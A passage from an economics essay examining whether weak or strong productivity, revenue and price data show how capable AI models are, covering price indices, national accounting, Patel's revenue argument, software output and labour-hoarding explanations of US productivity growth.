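| Zhu, hedonic index | Adjusting all models on sale for benchmark scores | 40% (29–59% with other methods) |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress* | Fixing the benchmark score | 80–90% |
| Roodman and Bye | Finding the cheapest way to reach a score | 92% |

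Looking only at the cheapest model explains part of the gap between 40% and 92%, but when Zhu did this, the price still fell only 37% to 57% a year, depending on how capable a model had to be. The studies also cover different tests and periods, and Zhu measured the price per token, whereas Roodman and Bye measured the cost per question. Zhu's data on how many tokens models use were too limited to show whether the price of a completed task had fallen.

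Even an accurate price index can exaggerate what cheaper AI is worth. Suppose the insurer pays 30 cents for AI to read each of its 100,000 claims a year, or $30,000. If the price falls by a factor of 725, the same money would cover 72.5 million claims, but the insurer still has only 100,000, so it saves almost $30,000 a year. It may find new uses for cheap AI, but these are presumably worth less than 30 cents each, or it would have paid for them before.

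Roodman and Bye's figure measures how quickly existing abilities become cheaper, not whether capability is rising. It would be just as large if the best models had stopped improving.

### How national accounts treat AI

The national accounts have no separate category for AI, so statisticians include it under software, computing equipment, research and other headings. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) describes how the accounting rules apply to AI.

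When a developer trains a model for its own long-term use, the cost should count as investment, and therefore as part of GDP. If a business pays per request to use somebody else's model, statisticians treat the payment as a cost of production, like electricity. They usually also treat renting computing power to adapt a model as a cost of production, even if the business will use the model for years. Spending on that adaptation is investment in economic terms, and leaving it out is one source of the unrecorded intangible capital behind the productivity J-curve.

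A 2025 revision of the international accounting rules deals with some of these cases. A software licence that lasts at least a year now counts as the customer's asset even if the software runs in the cloud. A long-term contract for dedicated cloud hardware can also count if the customer bears the risk of operating it. But the revision does not change the treatment of pay-per-use access, which is how most businesses buy AI models. Bontadini and colleagues add that no official price index captures how fast the price of AI is falling.

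Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate what a full correction would look like. They calculate that US spending on AI computing grew more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025. After adjusting for better chips and algorithms, they find AI output grew more than 2,000% a year. If all the quality improvement had passed directly into final goods and services, they estimate that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025.

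Korinek and McKelvey present these figures as an upper bound. Their measure of the AI economy, valued at 2023 prices, reached $31 trillion in 2025, roughly the size of the US economy. The true figure is almost certainly far lower, because nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. They do not think measurement error is yet large enough to change the headline figures much.

A rough calculation supports them. Price errors affect GDP mainly through what households buy and what firms invest in. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that worldwide sales of AI applications were $19 billion in 2025. Even if American households had bought all of them, their purchases would equal only 0.06% of US GDP. If the statistics missed a 13-fold price fall, they would then understate growth by about 0.16 percentage points. Missing the gap between Zhu's two indices would understate it by 0.03 points.

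Model development could account for more missing output. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that developers used about $110 billion of computing in the United States for training and research in 2025, or 0.36% of GDP. They also estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given quality falls by two-thirds each year. If statisticians missed that improvement entirely, they would understate GDP growth by about 0.4 percentage points. But the missing output would consist of better models, and would not show that those models had helped anyone outside the AI industry produce more.

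Korinek and McKelvey expect the statistics to miss more output in the future. Better chips and free websites still depended on people's time and attention, which limited how much output statisticians could miss. AI that replaces workers would not have that limit. However, a business that replaced its staff with AI would still sell something, and statisticians would count those sales. The risk of missing output is greatest where statisticians already measure it badly.

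### When uncounted output can explain a flat figure

Syverson's method also works for AI. Suppose capable models should have added one percentage point a year to growth in the three years to the end of 2025, but the official figures contain none of it. About $900 billion a year of output would be missing, more than nine times the consumer surplus that Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated for 2024. Even if that surplus had since doubled, it would fill less than a quarter of the gap. So mismeasurement is too small to reconcile the official figures with a claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but it could hide a gain of a few tenths of a percentage point a year.

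Mismeasurement matters much more for claims about particular kinds of work. Someone who says that chatbots have become very useful to people at home can ignore flat GDP, because GDP would look much the same whether or not they were right. The same is true of claims about much of government. But someone who says that AI has greatly raised output in retail or manufacturing needs another explanation if the statistics don't show it, since statisticians measure those industries fairly well.

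If an economist corrects productivity figures by raising measured AI output when models score better on benchmarks, the corrected figures cannot serve as independent evidence that the scores reflect real ability. They also depend on which benchmarks the economist chooses. Zhu found signs that six of the ten benchmarks anchoring the quality scale might have leaked into models' training data. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under one method it cut the estimated price fall from 53% a year to 30%.

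A single firm can often measure its output without price indices. An insurer, for example, can count the claims it settles per hour and check a sample for mistakes. If neither speed nor accuracy has improved, there is no uncounted output in claims handling to attribute to the AI.

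## When weak returns do point to missing capability

Low use, slow reorganisation and uncounted output can each explain a weak economic result without any fault in the models. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks people blame slow adoption far too readily. He calls that explanation "cope" and attributes AI companies' low revenue to the models' shortcomings (Patel, 2025, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*). He still expects AI that can do nearly all office work within a decade or two.

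### Patel's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Skilled, enterprising immigrants start contributing to an economy almost at once, although nobody redesigns the economy for them.
2. A model equal to such a worker would be easier to take on than a person. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer who had tried one copy would know what the next was like.
3. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would pay trillions for models that could do the same work.
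4. AI companies' revenue is "4 orders of magnitude" too small, meaning 10,000 times.
5. The models are therefore nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers.

The figure of 10,000 is too high. OpenAI's annualised revenue was then approaching $20 billion, and Anthropic's was $9–10 billion, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, that is about 1,000 times the two companies' combined revenue. A 10,000-fold gap would require wages of $300 trillion, more than twice the world's annual output. But the argument holds almost as well with a 1,000-fold gap.

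The argument is about complete replacement of human workers. Patel defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could fully automate, say, 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He takes the point about immigrants from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes's *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025) similarly describes AGI as a system that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding and running companies, and says it does not exist yet. Amodei agreed in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, saying that if such AI existed, "we would know it."

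So Patel's conclusion was hardly in dispute as it applies to complete workers. But he goes further when he writes that models "lack the capabilities necessary for broad economic value". A model that does a third of an accountant's work very well is not like an immigrant, because someone has to decide which third to hand over, connect the model to the accounts and reorganise the rest of the job. Slow adoption is still a good explanation for weak returns from such a model.

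Patel thinks the main missing ability is learning on the job. A biologist told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that no lab would train a new model for every such small judgement, while a human colleague learns to make hundreds of them as they work. Amodei answered in the interview that models already learn a great deal from what they read during a task, and that coding agents get to know a program by reading it. Patel suspected that programming is unusual because the code records so much of what a newcomer needs to know. Revenue figures can't show which ability is missing, since they would be low whichever one it was.

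### Whether hiring a model is like hiring a person

The essay *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* takes the opposite view from Patel. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, and two hundred years later farmers were still ploughing with horses. One reader commented that people who think of AI as a new technology expect the transition to take decades, while those who think of it as a new immigrant expect years, months or even weeks. Another reader doubted that the typical immigrant integrates within weeks, because very few start in senior jobs at a bank. The correction is fair, but Patel's argument still holds, since immigrants who start with odd jobs still earn wages.

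The history of steam partly supports Patel. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited pumping but not turning machinery. It burned enormous amounts of coal and was far too heavy for a vehicle. Anyone in 1750 who inferred from the lack of steam-driven mills that the engine couldn't drive one would have been right. Some of what historians call slow diffusion was time engineers spent improving the engine.

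The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison with immigrants more directly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limit: developing a capability, building a product around it, individuals learning to use it, and organisations and laws adapting. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives coding as an example. The language model comes first, then a code editor that uses it, then people making simple apps, and finally software tailored to each person.

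The guide's best evidence comes from ChatGPT. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically, so the capability had gone largely unused until the product improved. Patel could reply that a competent employee decides when to think hard without being told, so the need for a better product was itself a sign that the models weren't like employees.

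Permission is a more serious problem for the comparison. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a system can do from what people allow it to do. Society will not let AI run large medical experiments on people on its own, so even a brilliant model could not do the whole job of a medical researcher. They conclude that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", a common definition of AGI, describes the state of the world as much as the AI system. The same problem affects Patel's suggestion that the lack of trillions in revenue showed his earlier definition of AGI was too narrow. If someone adjusts the definition until only a system that earns trillions qualifies, low revenue rules out AGI by definition, and we learn nothing new about the models from it.

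In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen blames institutions. He notes that slow-moving sectors like government and universities make up a large and growing share of the economy. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, companies would still have to wait for regulators to approve them. He also argues that when a team's weakest member limits its results, that member will soon be a person, and much of a better model's extra ability will go to waste. Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, and says that none of his reasons involve pessimism about the models.

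Cowen's reasons explain slow growth better than they explain low revenue. Universities and drug companies already pay people to work within slow procedures. If a model could do a university administrator's job for less money, the university could save the salary even if its procedures stayed just as slow. Bottlenecks limit how much extra output AI can produce, but they don't explain why employers keep paying people for work that a model could do equally well.

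Liability, licensing and access to data do help explain that. A company can dismiss or sue an employee who makes a serious mistake, and a hospital can check a doctor's licence, but there is no settled equivalent for a model. A model can read all of a company's files in minutes, but only after the security team approves. Amodei said that when large firms buy even a popular coding tool, lawyers and compliance staff review it, executives have to understand why it is worth, say, $50 million, and managers then plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Small companies and individual programmers start using the same tool many months earlier. People face some of these obstacles too. A foreign doctor may need years to requalify, even though hospitals want to hire her and nobody doubts that she can do the work.

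Amodei estimates that trillions in revenue might arrive one or two years after human-level AI, and five at the very most. Low revenue is therefore strong evidence that companies have not already had human-level AI for five years, but it provides almost no evidence about the capability of a model released last month.

### The cost of checking

Frey expects AI to create a bottleneck in checking. A language model can give a wrong answer that looks right, so someone with the relevant expertise has to check it. A spreadsheet can pass on bad inputs, but it doesn't invent arithmetic, and a search engine doesn't make up its sources. In spring 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing fabricated citations, which its own reviewers missed and the opposing lawyers caught. Frey calls the burden of checking a "verification tax" and subtracts it from the time AI saves on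 the first draft.

Frey says the technology isn't weak, but the amount of checking it needs depends on how reliable it is. Firms also check people's work, especially that of junior staff. Checking counts against a model only when it exceeds what the firm would give a person in the same job.

The need to check a model's work can hide large improvements in the model. Suppose checking a settlement letter takes an insurer's staff 15 minutes and costs $15, while a mistake that reaches the customer costs $1,000. If checking catches every mistake, it saves money when more than 1.5% of letters contain one. A new model that cuts the error rate from 20% to 2% would save some correcting, but staff would still check every letter. A further fall to 1% would let them stop, so most of the time saved would come from the smaller improvement. Weak returns in work where mistakes are expensive may therefore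 mean only that models are still just below the reliability the work needs.

### AI company revenue as evidence

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. In June, Amodei described Anthropic as the AI company with the most revenue in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). If Anthropic still earns at least as much as OpenAI, their combined annualised revenue is $100 billion or more. The gap between AI companies' revenue and knowledge workers' wages would then have shrunk from about 1,000-fold to 300-fold in a year. Patel had expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions by 2030 without automating all knowledge work.

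Revenue shows that customers expect to benefit from AI, and renewed contracts suggest that many of them do. The total is harder to interpret, partly because revenue can be counted in different ways. Many news reports in September put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion, but Axios later reported that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. This change in accounting made the same business look 40% larger.

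Investors also pay some of AI companies' costs. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so customers covered less than half of its costs. Some of those costs were for developing future models, so the loss doesn't prove that OpenAI sells answers for less than they cost to produce. But outside funding lets a company charge less and give more away, which makes heavy use weaker evidence that customers would pay the full price.

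Falling prices hide growth in the amount of AI that people buy. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times as high as a year earlier. If its prices fell at the 40% annual rate that Zhu estimated, customers bought about five times as much. If prices fell 13-fold, as Roodman and Bye found for the cheapest way to reach a given score, customers bought nearly 40 times as much. A few months of flat revenue could mean that demand has stalled, that rivals have taken customers, or that price cuts have offset rising use.

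Cheap AI is a problem for the third step of Patel's argument. If models could do all knowledge work and competition pushed their price down to 1% of a human wage, firms could replace every knowledge worker and pay AI companies $300 billion a year rather than trillions. Patel's conclusion was still sound in 2025, because $30 billion of revenue at that price would have bought $3 trillion worth of work, a tenth of all knowledge work. Employers would have noticed handing over that much, and more than 90% of the executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment. But falling prices make revenue a worse test of whether AI can replace people and employment a better one.

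Enthusiasts can also infer too much from revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew roughly tenfold a year, from $100 million at the end of 2023 to $1 billion and then $9–10 billion. Three more years at that pace would take it to about $10 trillion, and a fourth close to the output of the whole world. Amodei expected growth to slow during 2026. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* compares this extrapolation to pressing a car's accelerator and concluding that the car will eventually exceed the speed of light. A forecast needs a reason for the growth to continue. If the reason is that models will soon do most human work, the revenue trend can't also be the evidence for that claim.

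### When a weak return is informative

A weak return points to missing capability when little else could have caused it. The evidence is strongest for jobs that need few complementary investments, because users can benefit without reorganising anything and the J-curve hardly applies. It is also stronger when anyone can enter the market, because newcomers can sell the service even if incumbents are slow. If nobody manages to serve a large, open market, that suggests the technology isn't good enough yet. In May 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that nobody had yet released a useful AI agent for booking travel, although the task seems simple for a person. Many companies could have profited from one, so unreliable models were a more likely explanation than a lack of interest.

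Weak returns are stronger evidence of missing capability when three conditions hold. The technology should be cheap enough to try that a sceptical boss or a tight budget can't prevent it. Users should be able to judge the output quickly, or checking it will cancel out the savings. And somebody should have enough to gain to make the effort of putting the technology to use.

Suppose capable models pay off unless at least one of five obstacles gets in the way, and each obstacle has an independent 30% chance of doing so. Capable models would then give weak returns 83% of the time. If incapable models always give weak returns, someone who initially thought the models were 50% likely to be capable should lower that estimate only to 45% after seeing a weak return. If each obstacle had a 3% chance instead, capable models would give weak returns 14% of the time, and the estimate should fall to 12%.

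The three kinds of work below meet more of these conditions than most, but none meets all of them.

| Condition | Software | Freelance work | Customer support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few complements | Partly: testing and deciding what to build still take time | Mostly: the client supplies a brief | Partly: the model needs customer records and authority to give refunds |
| Free entry | Yes | Yes | Limited: each company chooses its own system |
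| Cheap trial | Yes | Yes | Yes for advice to staff, less so for replacing them |
| Easily judged output | Often, though security flaws can stay hidden | Yes for a logo, no for a tax return | Mostly |
| Strong incentive | Yes | Yes | Yes, because staff are the main cost |

### The missing software

In 2025 sceptics argued that if AI made programmers much faster, the world should be full of new software, and it wasn't. This was a good test in principle, since anyone with a laptop can write a program and publish it the same day. Patel was still making the point in February 2026, when he asked Amodei where the "renaissance of software" was.

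The argument overstated how large a surge to expect. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that by mid-October 2025, between 15% and 19% of projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, showed traces of coding agents. In some of those projects, agents had contributed only a few changes. Even if agents had doubled the output of all these projects, total output would have risen by less than a fifth, assuming the projects were of average size.

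The surge has since become visible. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts new packages, software that programmers publish for others to reuse. After coding agents arrived in February 2025, growth in the number of new packages per month jumped to 23% on Python's main registry and 123% on Rust's. Programmers also created 67% more public projects on GitHub than in the previous twelve months, and the site now holds about two million instruction files for coding agents.

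The study warns that these counts don't establish how much usable software people gained or whether agents caused the increase. Programmers were already moving between languages before agents arrived, which may account for part of the rise in Rust. Still, nobody can now cite a lack of new software as evidence that the tools don't work. If agents did cause the surge, the sceptics were partly right about the earlier tools. Chatbots had been available to programmers since late 2022, so the delay would have been due more to the tools' limits than to slow adoption.

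Finished products have increased much less than code. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a study of 100,000 developers in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. Narayanan and Kapoor explain this by dividing software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that people can rely on. AI has greatly sped up the building, but the other two parts are largely unchanged.

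Amdahl's law gives the same result with plausible numbers. Earlier studies found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If coding takes 26% of their time and agents make it eight times faster, total output rises by 29%. Instant, perfect coding would raise it by only 35%. The 30% is therefore weak evidence about how well models write code. Eight times as many lines also may not contain eight times as much useful code.

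Weak returns are stronger evidence against the idea that models can replace software engineers, who do all three parts of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor say that deciding and delivering resist automation because people must take responsibility for the product, not because models lack capability. But they also say today's AI is too unreliable for teams to ship critical software without fully testing and understanding it, which is a fault in the models. In one set of logs they cite, only 44% of the code agents wrote remained in what developers saved. Code that developers accepted with little supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. The developers volunteered their logs, so these figures may not be typical.

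Employment data support the same conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the number of software engineers in the United States is still growing, though about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than Federal Reserve economists would expect without AI. Software is easy to try AI on and has few legal barriers, so complete replacement of workers should appear there first. Layoff announcements are a poor guide to replacement because many cuts are made before AI is in use. In a survey of over 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% because of AI they had put to use.

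### Freelance work and customer support

Freelance work changes quickly when a model becomes good enough. A reader of the essay on steam engines had been negotiating with artists over decorative capital letters for a website, which might have cost thousands of dollars and taken months of discussion. The reader stopped looking for artists the night image generators became adequate. Something similar happened to Chegg, which sold homework help. Students could switch to a chatbot without anyone's approval, and the company lost customers and laid off staff.

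These cases make it more informative when clients don't switch. Patel has spent years trying to build AI tools for his own podcast. He had no procurement department to persuade, he knew what good work looked like, and many of the tasks involved only text. He told Amodei that models did perhaps "a seven-out-of-ten job" of choosing the best clips from a transcript, and that he still hired people because he could not teach the models to improve over time, as he could an employee. This is one customer's experience with models up to early 2026, but it is better evidence of a capability gap than all the revenue figures in his essay, because few other explanations remain.

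Spending on freelancers is less informative than whether clients still pay people for jobs they have already tried giving to a model. A translator who secretly uses AI for most of a job may charge the same as before, leaving the client's spending unchanged. Researchers have also turned paid freelance jobs into tests for AI agents, which removes the effect of clients' habits from the results.

The AI assistant behind the 14% saving in Acemoglu's estimate helped novice customer-support workers by much more than that, but the most experienced workers gained little. Both groups worked for the same company with the same software, so slow adoption and missing data can't easily explain the difference. Frey notes that the assistant spread good practice quickly, which is little help to someone who already follows it. The most likely explanation is that the best staff had nothing to learn from this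 early assistant.

The comparison would be worth repeating with current models. If a company gave a model full access to its customer records and the authority to issue refunds, and its experienced staff still resolved no more cases per hour, few explanations would remain besides the model's limited capability or reliability. A sample of the answers staff rejected would help distinguish between the two by showing whether the failures clustered on particular kinds of case.

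## When strong productivity growth points to AI

Strong productivity growth is evidence of AI capability only if AI caused it, and productivity rises for many other reasons. US productivity has grown faster since 2022 than it did in the 2010s, and economists disagree about whether AI contributed much to the increase.

### Brynjolfsson's claim and the figures since

In February 2026 the US government cut its estimate of the jobs added during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while fourth-quarter GDP appeared to be on course for an annual growth rate of 3.7%. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that more output from hardly any extra workers meant higher productivity. He estimated that productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% over the past decade. He concluded that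 the country was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest phase", but said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth.

The official figures for 2025 turned out lower than Brynjolfsson's 2.7%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put productivity growth for the year at 2.2%. It then cut its estimate of fourth-quarter output growth from 2.6% to 1.5%, which lowered the year's productivity growth to 2.1%, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). The gap between 2.1% and 2.7% is nearly half of the acceleration that Brynjolfsson was explaining. Part of the gap may come from how annual growth is defined, since productivity in the fourth quarter of 2025 was 2.5% higher than a year earlier, which is closer to his figure.

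Growth since then has been uneven. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity* page gives an annualised rate of 3.6% for the third quarter of 2026, and the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the rise over the whole year. The other rows below come from The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*, FloorDaily and the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

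| Quarter | Growth on the previous quarter, annualised | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Q4 2025 | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.6% | 2.1% |

An annualised rate of 3.6% means productivity rose about 0.9% in three months. An error of 0.25% in measured hours would move the annualised rate by about one percentage point. The 3.6% is a preliminary estimate, and RTTNews' *U.S. Q1 Labor Productivity, Costs Growth Revised Lower* reported that the figure for the first quarter of 2026 fell sharply on revision. Year-over-year growth is steadier and shows no new surge.

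Annual figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) put 2025 in a longer perspective. They cover private businesses outside farming.

| Growth, % a year | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| TFP | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Output | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Hours worked | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
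| Capital | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Productivity has clearly grown faster than in the previous business cycle. But it grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, and TFP growth almost halved in the year that Brynjolfsson associated with the harvest phase. That phase requires firms to have already done much of their reorganising, and Peck's reporting suggested that most had barely started.

The revised job count may be wrong. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* explains that many businesses count unauthorised immigrants in the monthly survey but leave them out of their unemployment insurance reports, which require names and Social Security numbers. Statisticians use those reports to correct the survey. If the number of these workers grew in 2024 and 2025, as the institute thinks possible, the correction removed people who were still working and made productivity growth look too high. Even if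 all 403,000 of the jobs removed were real, the error would be only about a quarter of a percentage point. The institute still finds that trend growth has risen to 2.5%, from less than 2% in 2009–2019.

### Rival causes

Suppose the insurer kept all 100 of its claims staff through a slump in which 90 could have handled the work. When it later lets ten go, claims settled per person rise by 11%, although nobody works differently. Economists call keeping the extra staff labour hoarding. Many US employers held on to workers in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover quickly. Shedding those workers raises productivity, but this source of growth ends once they have gone.

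Firms can also use their existing staff and equipment more intensively. When a half-empty warehouse fills up, it ships more goods with the same shelves and nearly the same staff. Conventional growth accounting records this as TFP growth.

Capital deepening was the largest contributor to labour productivity growth in 2025, at 0.9 percentage points, slightly ahead of TFP. Data centres are an obvious possible cause. J.P. Morgan, cited by CFO Dive, estimates that large US technology companies might spend more than $500 billion on capital investment in 2026, up from $150 billion in 2023. Suppose such spending adds $300 billion a year, about 1% of GDP, to the stock of computing equipment, and the equipment has to earn 30% of its value each year to cover depreciation and a normal return. Growth accounting would then attribute 0.3 percentage points of annual growth to the equipment, which would need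 very few extra workers.

Spending on data centres could make AI spending and national productivity rise together even if the models did nothing useful for the people who bought them. But data centres probably had little to do with the strong growth of 2024. Information processing equipment, which includes servers, contributed 0.3 percentage points of that year's 2.7% growth in capital, down from 0.5 in 2022. Since capital's share of income is about 0.4, that amounts to roughly 0.1 percentage points of output growth. The bureau has not yet published the same detail for 2025.

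Average productivity can rise without any industry improving if work shifts toward industries with higher output per hour. If a fifth of all hours produce $150 of output each and the rest produce $50, the average is $70. Moving another 2% of all hours into the first group raises the average to $72, a gain of almost 3%.

The mix of workers has a similar effect. In 2020, when less-skilled workers were most likely to lose their jobs, the bureau's measure of labour composition rose 2.8%, and it fell 0.8% the next year as the economy reopened. In 2025, labour composition added 0.4 percentage points to labour productivity growth. AI might be responsible for some of that. A study by Brynjolfsson found that AI was hurting entry-level workers most, and a workforce with fewer beginners has more experience on average. An effect of AI could therefore appear under any heading in growth accounting, because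 the headings don't identify causes.

Strong productivity growth can be much weaker evidence of an AI effect when something else would also have raised growth. Suppose that productivity would have grown 1.3% a year without AI, that AI would add 0.5 percentage points, and that other influences give annual growth a standard deviation of 1 point. Average growth of 2.4% over three years is then 3.6 times as likely with the AI effect as without it. If the end of labour hoarding would have added 0.8 points a year anyway, it is only 1.1 times as likely.

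### Luck's case for labour hoarding

Philip Luck directs the economics programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. In July 2026 he argued for labour hoarding as an explanation of the strong productivity growth in CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. His main worry was the federal budget. In February the Congressional Budget Office had begun to assume that AI would raise productivity, and Luck estimated that federal borrowing could be about $2.2 trillion higher over a decade if the acceleration in productivity proved temporary.

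Luck first examined what accounted for the rise in labour productivity growth from about 1.3% a year in 2013–19 to 2.4% a year since 2022. Output growth hardly changed, but growth in labour input fell by about 1.3 percentage points. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3% to about 5%. He thinks the present looks more like the recovery after 2009, when productivity rose because employment had fallen faster than output. He also thinks it differs from the early years of the personal computer, 1987–95, when hours worked were still rising.

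The contrast with the 1990s is weaker evidence against AI than it seems. A technology that let firms produce the same output with fewer people would also slow hiring and leave output growth unchanged. Luck acknowledges this, but replies that capital growth fell too, which is hard to reconcile with heavy investment in labour-saving technology. That reply works better for robots than for AI, because a firm that pays for each request to a model records a running cost, and its own capital need not grow.

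His result also depends on the starting period. In 2013–19, employers were still rehiring after the financial crisis, so hours grew unusually fast. Across whole business cycles, growth in hours barely changed, from 0.6% a year in 2007–19 to 0.5% in 2019–25, while output growth rose from 2.1% to 2.7%, so labour productivity growth rose by 0.7 points. The 2019–25 period begins before the hoarding, so workers whom firms kept on in 2021 and had released by 2025 don't affect this rise. Hoarding therefore probably explains much of the pattern since 2022 but not the whole improvement since 2019. The longer improvement does little to support the case for AI, because almost half of the period came before ChatGPT.

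### Adjusting for how hard firms work their resources

Luck's second piece of evidence comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which publishes a version of TFP that removes changes in how intensively firms use workers and equipment. In growth rates,

adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − growth in utilisation

The bank infers utilisation largely from hours per worker, since nobody observes it directly and employers who get busier tend to lengthen the working week before they hire. Over the four quarters to early 2026, adjusted TFP grew 0.07%, while labour productivity grew about 2.5%.

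On this measure, almost none of the recent growth came from better technology. But the measure covers only one year, and it infers extra effort from longer hours. If AI made a firm reluctant to hire and its remaining staff worked longer weeks, the adjustment would wrongly attribute some of the gain to extra effort.

As a rough estimate, if normal TFP growth is 0.6% and the standard deviation is again 1 point, a result of 0.07% is 0.68 times as likely with an AI effect of half a point as with no effect. Someone who began at even odds would then put the chance of such an effect at 40%. For an effect of 1.8 points, Anthropic's first estimate, the chance would be 7%. The figure is therefore strong evidence against a large AI boom in that year but weak evidence against a modest gain.

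### Comparing industries

If AI were driving productivity growth, the industries that use it most should have gained the most. Luck tested this with six measures of industries' exposure to AI, one based on about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted which industries would see slower growth in hours worked after 2022 or faster productivity growth by 2024.

He then replaced AI exposure with a measure of labour hoarding, meaning how far each industry had held on to surplus workers through 2021. This did predict the later slowdown in hours. When he put labour hoarding and an AI measure into the same regression, hoarding still strongly predicted the slowdown, and none of the AI measures did.

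Some of the relationship with hoarding could be an artefact. If an industry's recorded hours for 2021 were overstated, it would appear to have hoarded workers that year and shed them afterwards. A comparison between industries also can't explain a change that they all shared. But the comparison supported hoarding as an explanation for the acceleration and did not support AI, and anyone who attributes the acceleration to AI has to explain that result.

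How much the failure counts against AI depends on how large an effect the test could have found. Suppose there are 60 industries, and their changes in annual productivity growth vary by 3 points for reasons unrelated to AI. The standard error of the estimated AI effect is then

3 / √60 ≈ 0.39 points

If an industry one standard deviation above average in exposure gained an extra 0.5 points a year, the test would detect this only about a quarter of the time. It would almost always detect a gain of 2 points. With these invented but plausible numbers, a null result has a likelihood ratio of 0.79 for the smaller effect and almost zero for the larger one. Six null results are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be, because measures of AI exposure tend to pick out the same industries.

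Luck says his results have a similar limit. They rule out effects large enough to move whole industries by 2024, but not significant effects inside firms. If one law firm doubled its output with AI while most of its competitors used AI only to tidy up emails, the average for legal services would barely change. The detailed industry data also ended in 2024, before coding agents spread and before the year Brynjolfsson's claim was about.

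### What the later data add

TFP rose in 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade, according to a Targeted News Service summary of figures released on 20 November 2026. In 2024 it rose in 13 of 21, led by retail and agriculture, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025). Fewer industries improved in the year when AI's productivity gains were supposed to start appearing. These counts treat small and large industries alike, so the gains could still be substantial where they occurred.

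Labour productivity in wholesale trade rose 4.4% in 2025, with output up and hours down, although the industry is not an obvious place to expect large gains from language models. Wholesalers may have used AI to manage their stock, but a rush to import goods before new tariffs would also have helped them move more goods per worker. The new release doesn't measure AI use, so it can't show whether AI contributed, but researchers can use it to repeat Luck's test with another year of data.

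The best industry-level evidence for AI comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that the sector's output per worker rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, against 2.2% in the whole economy. The sector has only 1.8% of US employment but produces a much larger share of US output. If that share is about 6% of GDP, growing 6 points faster than its average since 2010 would add nearly 0.4 points to national growth.

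That sector average was already 7.7% a year, so most of the 13.7% can't be new. Capital in the information sector also grew quickly, by 6.4% a year from 2019 to 2024, while output grew 6.0% and TFP only 1.8% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). A new data centre raises output per worker simply because it needs so few workers.

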